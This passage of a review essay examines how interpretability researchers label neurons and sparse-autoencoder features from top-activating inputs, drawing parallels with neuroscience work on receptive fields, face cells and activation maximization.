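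They also explain why a sparse autoencoder might favor such phrases. Suppose a phrase adds 1.0 to the model's state along one direction. The reasoning adds a vector of the same length, but spread over 100 directions, so it adds about 0.1 along each. In their simplified model, the penalty on activations subtracts a fixed amount from each number and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the phrase's value drops to 0.7 and the reasoning almost disappears. The autoencoder would then have a feature for the phrase and none for the reasoning, even though the model's state contained both.

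Broader sampling would help with only half of this problem. People often write "First, I need to" about tires and crockery, so a ranking over ordinary text might well include such passages. It would not include the reworded candy problem, because the feature doesn't fire on it. Natural passages also differ from each other in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what raised the activation. Inserting three tokens leaves the rest of a text unchanged, so if the activation rises, the insertion caused it.

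Another fix is to check whether inputs that fit a proposed label activate the neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports that concepts chosen with such a check activated their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those from the best previous method. The check removes plainly wrong labels, but it may not help with reasoning, because a language model that writes examples of reasoning will probably include the stock phrases, so the label will pass.

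### Inputs that the feature misses

A list of top-activating inputs contains only inputs on which the feature fired, so it can't show what the feature misses. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test, described earlier, avoids this problem by choosing new inputs for their content. For each feature, they gave 15 activating passages, including the ten strongest, to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten new texts.

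They deliberately gave the language model no label. If it had written from a label such as "harmful requests", a text that failed to activate the feature could have meant either that the feature was unreliable or that the label was too broad. The most likely remaining doubt is whether the new texts resemble the feature's real examples. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

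Most features did well, but of the 82 interpretable features that fired on at most half of the new texts, 23 fired on at most a fifth. Larger autoencoders did worse, averaging 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific one covers. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does. The training penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature fires than when two do.

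The averages may be too favorable because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened passages. In the million-feature autoencoder they studied most closely, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features remained. Features that depend on a long context are therefore mostly missing from the results.

Looking at any number of additional top-activating inputs would not help here. Choosing inputs by their content is enough to detect the failure, with no need to intervene on the network or carefully edit a text. But this only corrects what people believe about the feature, so anyone who wants to detect all algebra will still need the second feature.

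### Features driven by what is missing

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons in image classifiers that respond to the absence of a concept. It defines a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from the concept and something else that raises the activation.

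The invented feature from the first section has both, with a weight of 1.0 on second-person fiction (B) and −2.0 on D. A peaceful text adventure that contains D gets a total of 1.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the feature's activation is zero, the same as for the news report of an assault. The activations don't show that the feature would have fired on the text adventure without D. The feature's strongest inputs don't contain D, so a reader has no reason to consider it.

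To find such concepts, Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that gave each neuron its lowest value before any threshold. They then took the 100 images that activated the neuron most and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. This table shows the average activation for two classifiers:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
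| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Only a small part of the drop comes from damaging the image, since a random patch lowered the average much less. In a third classifier, a vision transformer, the least activating patches also lowered the average more than random ones did, but the difference was smaller.

Hesse and colleagues also tested labels of the form "X and not Y" from an older method, which compares where a neuron is active with where concepts appear in a dataset. For the VGG19 neurons with such labels, the average activation was 2.51 for patches showing the "not" concept and 2.53 for random patches. The neurons were rarely active where the "not" concept appeared in the dataset, but the concept didn't suppress them.

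Such mistakes can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction trained the model not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When the researchers added patches to malignant lesions instead, the model classified only 17% of them correctly, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for the patch's absence as well raised this to 43%.

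Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, doubt that the least activating images are the best way to study what inhibits a feature. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so a very negative total has the same effect as a slightly negative one. In later layers, these images often have no visible connection to what the feature responds to. Negative weights matter when they stop a feature from firing where it otherwise would. A feature for bananas might need them to avoid firing on a duck's bill, which has a similar shape and color.

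Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that both excite and inhibit a feature, which they call maximally tense images. They estimate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's total, then add up the positive contributions (E⁺) and the sizes of the negative ones (E⁻). The total is roughly E⁺ − E⁻. Suppose the duck's bill has E⁺ = 5.0 and E⁻ = 5.2, and a plain wall has 0 and 0.2. Both totals are −0.2 and both activations are zero, but only the duck's bill would make the feature fire if the negative weights were removed.

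The objection applies less to the patch experiment than to a bare list of least activating images. Hesse and colleagues pasted their patches into images on which the neuron was already highly active, so the patches reduced activations that the network uses. The experiment doesn't show how often this suppression happens in ordinary photographs, but tense images are useful for studying that.

Superposition can make an image tense, because it makes unrelated features interfere with each other and a network can use negative weights to cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. When the networks had fewer hidden units than the task requires, inputs unrelated to a given output made large positive and negative contributions to it, which canceled out. In the later layers of a real image classifier, the same images tended to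 be tense for many features, as one would expect from interference. A tense image can therefore suggest what inhibits a feature, but confirming this requires changing the image.

### Sampling faults and inference faults

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts labelling in a general form. A concept is a function *c*(*x*) that gives the probability that the concept is present in input *x*. If *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, then:

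label = the concept *c* for which similarity(*f*, *c*) is highest

Methods differ in how they measure similarity and in which concepts they consider. But any measure that depends only on the concepts' values in the dataset gives the same score to two concepts whose values match on every input. Adding data helps only if it includes inputs where the two differ.

By this standard, the errors for the snow and dogs neuron, BERT's neuron 221 and the features with low sensitivity come from poor sampling. Inputs that expose these errors already exist, and researchers can find them among weaker activations, in another corpus or by searching for the content that the label names. The reasoning features are partly a sampling problem too, since the phrases also occur in other text. But sampling shows only what covaries with the activation. Researchers need to intervene to tell whether the phrases or something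 that accompanies them causes the activation, and whether an absent concept suppresses a neuron or merely tends not to occur with it.

Sampling inputs with a wider range of activations may still be the better first step. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave a language model different kinds of evidence about sparse-autoencoder features in image models, then asked it which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. For one image model and a set of bird photographs, the language model was right 64.3% of the time when it had seen only top-activating images. Adding images with low activations raised this to 70.3%. Adding reconstructed images that showed the effect of turning the feature up or down raised it only to 65.4%, and adding both kinds raised it to 71.4%.

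The test probably understates the value of intervention, though. It measures prediction on unedited photographs, where a label that names the wrong property will predict almost as well as the right one if the two properties nearly always occur together. Gu and colleagues also changed the feature instead of the photograph, so their intervention tested what the feature adds to the image rather than what makes it fire.

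## What neuroscience learned from mapping receptive fields

Neuroscientists labelled brain cells by the stimuli that made them fire decades before anyone did the same with artificial neurons. They ran into many of the same problems, and some of their solutions also apply to artificial networks.

From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the receptive fields of visual neurons in cats by presenting spots and bars of light and recording which ones changed a neuron's firing. They worked in the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point to the cortex for signals from the eyes. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, quote Hubel and Wiesel's definition of a "simple" cell. A cell is simple if its receptive field divides into excitatory and inhibitory areas, effects add up within each area, the two kinds of area oppose each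 other, and a map of the areas predicts how the cell responds to spots of various shapes. Hubel and Wiesel called the other cells "complex".

The last condition is a real test of the map, because the map has to predict responses to stimuli that weren't used to make it. But Carandini and colleagues point out that if the map of a simple cell makes bad predictions, a strict reader has to reclassify the cell as complex, so the theory of simple cells can never be proven wrong.

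### The spike-triggered average

Hand-picked bars can only reveal a preference for something the researcher thought of trying. The spike-triggered average removes much of that choice. The researcher shows random noise, such as a grid of pixels that keep changing in brightness, and averages the images that came just before the neuron's spikes (the electrical pulses it sends to other neurons). If *r*(*x*) spikes follow image *x*, then:

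spike-triggered average = sum of *r*(*x*) × *x* over all images / sum of *r*(*x*) over all images

Brightness is measured relative to the mean, so the noise averages out to zero and any remaining pattern comes from the neuron. Unlike a list of top-activating inputs, the average includes every image that drew a response and weights each one by the size of that response.

The method suits a neuron that works like this:

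response = *f*(*w* · *x*)

Here *w* is a filter, a list of weights for the pixels, and *f* is a nonlinear function such as a threshold. A sparse-autoencoder feature has the same form, with the encoder vector as its filter and the model's internal state in place of the image. The spike-triggered average recovers the direction of *w* if the stimuli are spread symmetrically in every direction around their mean, as uncorrelated Gaussian noise is, and if *f* does not give the same output for opposite stimuli.

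A hypothetical neuron with two input pixels shows why the first condition matters. Each pixel is bright (+1) or dark (−1), and the neuron fires whenever the left pixel is bright, regardless of the right one. In the noise set, all four combinations are equally common. In the photograph set, the two pixels usually match, as neighboring pixels in photographs do.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | Response | Images in noise set | Images in photograph set |
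|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Spike-triggered average** | | | **(+1, 0)** | **(+1, +0.5)** |

The noise gives the right answer. The photographs make the right pixel look half as important as the left one, although the neuron ignores the right pixel. A researcher can correct this error by measuring the correlation between the pixels (0.5) and removing its effect, but that works because the neuron is so simple.

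The method can be very accurate under good conditions. Carandini and colleagues show a guinea pig retinal cell for which a model with one filter and one fixed nonlinearity explained 81% of the variance in firing rate on new noise. They add that almost any change to the noise would quickly make the predictions worse. At higher contrast, for example, the cell becomes less sensitive and the model requires a new filter.

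### A cell that the average misses

Complex cells, which make up about half of the cells in V1, break the second condition. A typical one responds to a bar of the right width and orientation whether the bar is lighter or darker than the background. Suppose its response is the square of the bar's contrast, and compare it with a cell that responds only to light bars:

| Contrast of the bar | Cell that responds to light bars | Cell that squares the contrast |
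|---|---|---|
| −1 (dark) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (no bar) | 0 | 0 |
| +1 (light) | 1 | 1 |
| **Spike-triggered average** | **+1** | **0** |

The bar completely determines the second cell's response, but dark and light bars cancel out in the average. The result is zero, the same as for a cell that ignores bars.

Spike-triggered covariance solves this problem by measuring the spread of the images as well as their mean. If the three contrasts are equally common, their variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The variance rises to (1 + 1)/2 = 1 when the contrasts are weighted by the second cell's responses, which shows that contrast matters to the cell. For images with many pixels, the method finds patterns along which the images that preceded spikes vary more, or less, than images in general.

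For most complex cells in cats, this analysis found two such patterns. Both are made of light and dark stripes, with one shifted a quarter of a cycle from the other. If the cell squares its match with each pattern and adds the results, its response stays the same when the stripes move sideways, because sin² + cos² = 1. This fits the energy model, an older theory of complex cells.

The method needs tens of thousands of stimuli and misses any change that affects neither the mean nor the variance. In some monkey cells it revealed further patterns, including ones that suppress firing, which the energy model doesn't include. Its predictions for natural images were consistently better than those of the spike-triggered average, but for most complex cells they were still far less accurate than the noise in the recordings would allow.

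Another solution is to map the cell with natural images, which are closer to its normal input, but the map then depends on the images used. Carandini and colleagues describe an experiment that mapped V1 neurons in three ways, with artificial gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and films that imitated natural viewing. Each map predicted responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other two. The patterns that excited a neuron were much the same across the maps, but those that inhibited it differed. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar but stronger effect in BERT's neurons when they changed the corpus.

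### How much of V1 is still unexplained

In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. They calculated the explained share by multiplying the share of neurons that researchers had properly sampled by the share of those neurons' behavior that standard models could predict.

*What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides by Olshausen, shows how he arrived at the 85%. Researchers miss 5–10% of neurons because their electrical signals are small, another 5–10% because they don't seem to respond to visual stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire, since an electrode moving through the cortex finds the busiest neurons most easily. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen estimated that 40% of neurons were adequately sampled, which he considered generous. Models typically explained 30–40% of the variance in responses to natural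 scenes. Multiplying the two shares gives 12–16%, which leaves roughly 85% unexplained.

The calculation is only a rough guide. It counts every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained, although the standard models might predict some of them well. A neuron's response to the same image also varies from trial to trial, and no model of the stimulus can predict that variation. Another estimate in Carandini and colleagues' review allows for this noise, and the models still account for only about 40% of the explainable variance in V1. For V4, a later visual area, preliminary figures were about 10%, though the V4 model left out how responses change over time.

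*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) rejects the conclusion that simple stimuli have misled the field. The models that did badly on natural scenes were mostly versions of the old model, with one or two filters and a fixed nonlinearity. Researchers using artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings had already discovered further mechanisms, including adjustments to brightness and contrast, adaptation to recent stimuli, and suppression by the surrounding image. A model that leaves these out will fail on photographs, so its failure is not evidence of unknown mechanisms.

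Rust and Movshon also object to mapping cells with natural images because those images contain correlations, as in the two-pixel example. Correcting for the correlations is straightforward for a simple system, but for a more complex one researchers have to assume something about the computation they are trying to discover. Rust and Movshon prefer to build models from artificial stimuli and test those models with natural images.

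Their explanation for the failures is plausible, but they hadn't shown that it was enough. They wrote that no one had shown a V1 neuron responding to natural stimuli in a way that contradicted the fuller model, but they acknowledged that no one could fit that model to an individual cell, which left little chance of finding a contradiction.

Some later evidence suggests that the filters were part of the problem. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compares neural networks that predict the activity of V1 neurons in macaques. Networks that started from a varied set of complex filters did much better than those that started from the classical striped ones, especially for neurons that prefer complex patterns. In neuroimaging, Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020) argue in *Keep it real* that models from tightly controlled experiments often explain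 little outside the conditions that produced them.

Rust and Movshon make an exception for higher areas of the cortex, where nobody knows the circuitry and natural images may be the only way to begin. The best-known cells in those areas respond to faces.

### Face cells

The inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, contains clusters of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers call the neurons face cells and the clusters face patches. Both names are based on the neurons' top-activating inputs.

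An early question was whether each face cell stood for a particular person. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* represents each face as a point in a high-dimensional space and finds that a macaque face cell's firing rate depends only on the face's position along a single line through that space. Faces that differed only in directions perpendicular to that line could look drastically different and still produce identical responses. A researcher who saw only the faces that drove a cell most strongly might wrongly conclude that it stood for a particular person.

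Researchers could make a similar mistake with human neurons. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus of patients who looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They found 102 neurons that responded to more than one celebrity. For 42 of these, the celebrities looked alike, for example in skin tone or eye shape. Someone trying to label these neurons could easily have looked for something the celebrities were known for instead.

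#### Faces that aren't there

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, tested whether face cells respond only to faces. They recorded from face cells in two macaques, and the cells looked very selective in standard tests with isolated objects. In the middle face patch, the selectivity index for faces over other objects averaged about 0.63, which corresponds to responding more than four times as strongly to faces. Responses to bodies were weak.

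They then showed large natural photographs and moved them so that different parts fell within the cells' receptive fields. When something hid a person's face, the cells responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the picture. The cells did the same for people with baskets or paper bags over their heads. These responses took longer to appear. Responses to hidden faces stood out from responses to the rest of the picture after 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for the same faces uncovered.

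A visible bit of neck or hair could in principle explain this, so Arcaro and colleagues also edited photographs to show the same object twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The cells responded more strongly to the object above the body, which is good evidence that the body causes part of the response.

The body made no difference when a real face was present, probably because the response was already near its maximum. The strongest inputs are therefore misleading here. They would all be clear faces, with or without bodies, and comparing them would suggest that bodies are irrelevant. The body affects the response only when the face is missing or ambiguous. Tests with isolated objects also missed this effect because they removed the context from which the animal could infer where a face should be, much as short passages remove context that matters for language-model features.

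#### General features predict face selectivity

Arcaro and colleagues' results are compatible with a broader label, such as "a face, seen or implied". Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, challenge the label more directly. They measured how neurons in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects, and found that a neuron's graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Those responses should predict little about this preference if the cells detect specifically facial parts, such as eyes and noses.

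Features from artificial networks trained to recognize objects in general accounted for this relationship, while color, simple shape, and features from networks trained to recognize faces did not. Vinken and colleagues therefore describe a face cell as measuring an object's position along a direction in a general space of objects. Faces lie far along that direction, which makes them the most effective stimulus. The researchers criticize studying only the most effective stimuli, because the weaker responses to other objects contained information about the cells that the responses to faces did not.

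Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) give a human example of how the choice of stimuli can create an apparent category in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*. They used brain scans of three people who had seen pictures of 720 kinds of thing. In a face-selective region, the average response to nine face concepts was clearly higher than to nine object concepts. Across all 720, however, the responses formed one continuous, skewed distribution with no gap between faces and everything else. Comparing two hand-picked groups can therefore make a gradual difference look sharp. Because a scan averages over many neurons, this result can't settle how individual cells behave.

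#### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

The most recent evidence supports part of the old label. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from face patches in three macaques. They showed one of the animals 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. They used AlexNet, an image classifier, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 60. For each cell, they looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicted its firing. The weights define the cell's axis, the direction in the space of images along which its response increases.

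They calculated each face cell's axis twice, once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces. The two axes were unrelated, and neither explained any of the variance in the cell's responses to the other kind of image. If the cell simply measured how face-like an image is, the axes should have agreed.

The timing explained why. Shi and colleagues recalculated the axes in windows of 20 milliseconds and found that the two agreed at first. Then, about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis changed across the population within 20 milliseconds:

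| Stimulus | 50–100 ms after it appears | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Non-face object | Firing increases in the direction of faces | The same |
| Face | Firing increases in the direction of faces | In most cells the direction reverses, and the cell becomes sensitive to finer details of the face |

The reversal was clear in 62% of cells in one face patch and 57% in another. One cell became sensitive to a combination that included the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. A program that Shi and colleagues had trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the later ones. The later responses were better than the early ones for identifying individual faces, given enough cells, but worse with only a few.

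Two controls make the result more convincing. AlexNet's own units, which have a single axis by construction, gave similar axes for faces and objects, so the method doesn't create the difference. Strong firing alone doesn't explain the switch either. Pictures of animal bodies without faces didn't trigger the switch, even though they drove the cells harder than some faces did, and some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses.

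The comparison with bodies also helps interpret Arcaro and colleagues' results. The switch apparently distinguishes a face from a body that merely implies one, which a high firing rate can't do. It is an imperfect face detector, because dog faces had variable effects and objects that look like faces had weaker effects.

This only partly justifies the label "face cell." After the switch, the cells have a code specific to faces, which a single direction in a general object space can't explain. Before the switch, and for other objects throughout, the general description still holds. Early on, a high firing rate suggests that the image looks like a face, but later it may mean that this particular face has widely spaced eyes. A label that covers both meanings would have to include the time and the kind of stimulus. Many studies average a cell's firing over the whole response, which mixes the two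 codes.

The purpose of the switch is still somewhat uncertain. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a change from detecting a face to telling faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, who wasn't involved, suggests that it could also reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience. Shi and colleagues favor local circuits within the face patches as the cause, but Doris Tsao, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that the team lacks "clinching evidence".

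### Tuning curves in a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of what a face cell does, so its label can't be checked against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor with about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and game consoles. They recorded every transistor while the chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

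In one analysis, they treated a transistor's switching as if it were a neuron's spikes and compared it with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Some transistors had strong tuning curves, switching much more often at some brightness levels than at others. A neuron with such a curve might have been given a label such as "responds to medium brightness". But Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors in their examples had no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suggest that the tuning probably came from differences between stages of a game, which change both what the processor is doing and what is on the screen.

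The measurements were accurate, and the tuning would have helped to predict the transistors' activity within those games, but the label would still have misidentified the cause. A chip is a different kind of system from a brain, and three games are a very narrow set of stimuli. Recording more transistors, or recording them more precisely, would not have exposed the mistake, but programs that varied the brightness independently of everything else might well have.

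### What carries over to artificial networks

Some of neuroscience's difficulties largely disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can read every unit, so they don't miss the ones that rarely fire, although they may still exclude them later, as Tian and colleagues did in their sensitivity test. The same input also gives essentially the same activation each time, so noise can't explain bad predictions. Oikarinen and Weng's labels for ResNet-50 neurons reached a correlation of 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance, and in principle a better description could account for the rest.

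Researchers also don't need a spike-triggered average to find a feature's filter, because they have the encoder vector. But that filter applies to the model's internal state, which is computed from the text through many nonlinear steps, so the problem of the squared response can return when the feature is compared with the text. For example, a feature driven by strong opinions could fire equally on glowing and scathing reviews, and so have no correlation with how positive a review is.

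Ordinary text is a natural stimulus, so the problem of correlated stimuli applies in full to language models. Complete access to a network doesn't remove the problem, as Jonas and Kording's study of transistors shows, but artificial networks make Rust and Movshon's advice much easier to follow. A researcher can run a passage, change one word and run it again as many times as necessary, whereas a neuroscientist has limited recording time and neurons that adapt to recent stimuli.

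The switch in face cells has no exact counterpart in a sparse-autoencoder feature. The feature takes one value at each token and its encoder vector is fixed, so it can't reverse direction partway through a response. But because the earlier layers are nonlinear, what raises its activation could still differ between kinds of text. Shi and colleagues' comparison of faces and objects suggests a way to check. For a feature labelled "harm", a researcher could study what raises the activation among harmful texts separately from what raises it among harmless ones. The activation might increase as harmless texts come closer to describing harm, but depend on something else among harmful texts, such as whether they are written in the second person. A single ranking of all the texts would mix these two patterns.

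## Testing labels with synthesized and altered inputs

A ranking of top-activating inputs includes only inputs that someone has already collected. Researchers can also synthesize an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible, or alter an existing input slightly and measure how the unit's activation changes.

### Activation maximization

Activation maximization starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step to raise one unit's activation. Each step calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step like this:

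*x* ← *x* + η × ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation on image *x*, and η sets the step size. The search ends at an image where no small change can increase the activation, although a very different image might activate the unit more strongly.

Without further constraints, the result is usually a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person. Most versions therefore include a regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general objective:

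*x*\* = the image *x* for which *f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is highest

*R*(*x*) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how much that counts. The choice of *R* can decide what the picture shows. Suppose an image contains an amount *a* of fine speckle and an amount *b* of a smooth curve, the unit's activation is 3*a* + 2*b*, and λ is 0.5:

| Penalty *R* | Best *a* (speckle) | Best *b* (curve) | Activation |
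|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 10*a*² + *b*² | 0.3 | 2 | 4.9 |

The unit is the same in both rows and responds more to speckle than to curves. But with the heavier penalty on speckle, the picture shows almost only a curve, so a reader would label the unit a curve detector.

Regularizers used in practice suppress fine detail, require the image to keep activating the unit when shifted or rotated, or restrict the search to images that a generative network can produce. Fel and colleagues object to generative networks because nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the generator. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the waves' positions. MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. When Fel and colleagues removed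 both steps, the target unit's activation more than doubled, but the images became less like photographs.

### Images evolved for face cells

Researchers can't calculate a gradient for a living neuron, so they search by trial and error. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues showed monkeys images from a generative network and used a cell's firing rates to choose the next batch. Over many rounds, the images evolved until they drove face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 64 spikes per second above its background rate for its evolved images, compared with 26 for human faces.

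Bardon and colleagues then asked people what the images looked like. They used 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that preferred other objects. The generator can't produce realistic photographs, so as a control they used it to rebuild photographs of faces in its own style.

| Images | People who saw a face | Average "faceness" rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
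| Faces rebuilt by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The other experiments gave similar results. When people described each image in one word of their choice, the most common word for the images evolved for face cells was "monkey" (14%), and only 4% wrote "face". When they had to choose from five categories, they chose "face" for these images 44% of the time it was available, compared with 27% for the images evolved for other cells.

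The label "face" is therefore wrong if it means that these cells respond only to faces, because images that few people see as faces can drive them as hard as real faces do. The generator's style can't explain most of why people didn't see faces in these images, since people recognized the real faces it rebuilt. But the images evolved for these cells did look slightly more like faces than the images evolved for other cells. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that are common in faces, which fits the recordings with ordinary objects described earlier.

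The judges were human but the cells belonged to monkeys, which might see faces where people don't. Strong firing also may not mean that a cell is processing the image as a face. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, pictures of bodies drove face cells strongly without triggering the switch to a face-specific code. Testing whether evolved images trigger that switch would help to settle how far the old label still applies.

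The choice of image generator also affects the result. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording site in a monkey's visual system, one with a texture generator and one with a generator of realistic objects. At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images drove the site about equally, and the bird's neck had a similar curve. Someone who saw only the bird would probably have mislabeled the site. In V1, all ten texture searches succeeded and all ten object searches failed, so the generator can also determine whether a search finds anything.

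### Predicted best stimuli

Another approach is to train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses, use activation maximization on the network to synthesize an image, and test that image on the real neuron. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this in V1 of five mice. They recorded responses to about 5,000 photographs on one day, synthesized the images overnight, and tested them on the same neurons over the following days.

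The textbook stimulus for a V1 neuron is a Gabor, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The synthesized images instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their synthesized image than to the best Gabor the model could find. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, and only two neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor. The synthesized images also drew stronger responses than the best matching patches from 5,000 new photographs for 114 of the 150. These were neurons whose responses the model predicted fairly well, so the figures may not hold for all of V1.

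However, the best stimulus does not fully describe the neuron. When Walker and colleagues used each synthesized image as a linear filter, it predicted the neuron's responses less well than the ordinary receptive field did. A later paper, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, therefore synthesizes both the most and the least exciting images for neurons in macaque V1 and V4.

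Also in 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used synthesized images to control neurons in V4 of three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes the data. The researchers modeled each recording site using the internal activity of AlexNet, then synthesized patterns that the model predicted would drive that site strongly. According to *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of such experiments in V1 and V4, the neurons' responses matched the predictions. This is good evidence for the predictive model, but it doesn't supply a label, because a researcher can control a neuron with patterns that nobody knows how to describe.

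### The occlusion experiment

In photographs, a dog's eyes almost always appear with the rest of its face, so top-activating examples can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. Many researchers expected synthesized images to show this better by isolating the part the unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this expectation on units of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

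In one experiment, researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants looked at reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

They were right 68% of the time with synthesized images, 66–67% with dataset examples or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would give 63%. The synthesized images helped a little, about as much as ordinary photographs did. Covering part of an image with a square is imprecise, since the square may hide only part of what drives the unit or may hide other things too.

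Later work improved the synthesized images but did less to justify using them alone. Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 174 people on three networks. The older synthesized images gave no significant benefit over no images, while MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. But they tested only output units, which stand for known classes such as "broccoli", and they didn't compare MACO images with dataset examples. They also had to move the squares because people with no reference images were right 83% of the time in a pilot with the original placement.

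Dataset examples helped people more than synthesized images when researchers did compare the two, on an easier task in which people choose which of two different photographs activates a unit more. In Borowski (2020), *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and more often with natural ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses and found that natural images helped more in all nine models they tested.

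Even those scores are probably too high, because the task also shows images that activate the unit least, which lets people rule out an answer without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the top-activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information. People were still right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another.

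Colin and colleagues showed people a synthesized image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps for each sparse-autoencoder feature, and asked them to click where the feature would fire in a new photograph or to describe it in words. Of the six models, people described DINOv2's features most confidently, but they were worst at locating those features, and their descriptions agreed least. Confidence in a label is therefore poor evidence that it's right.

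*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) offers one reason why synthesized images help so little. A classifier processes them largely differently from real photographs, even when both activate the same output unit. The paper compared how each layer of a classifier responded to a synthesized image for a class, such as "cat", and to real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these responses differed about as much as responses to photographs of two different classes.

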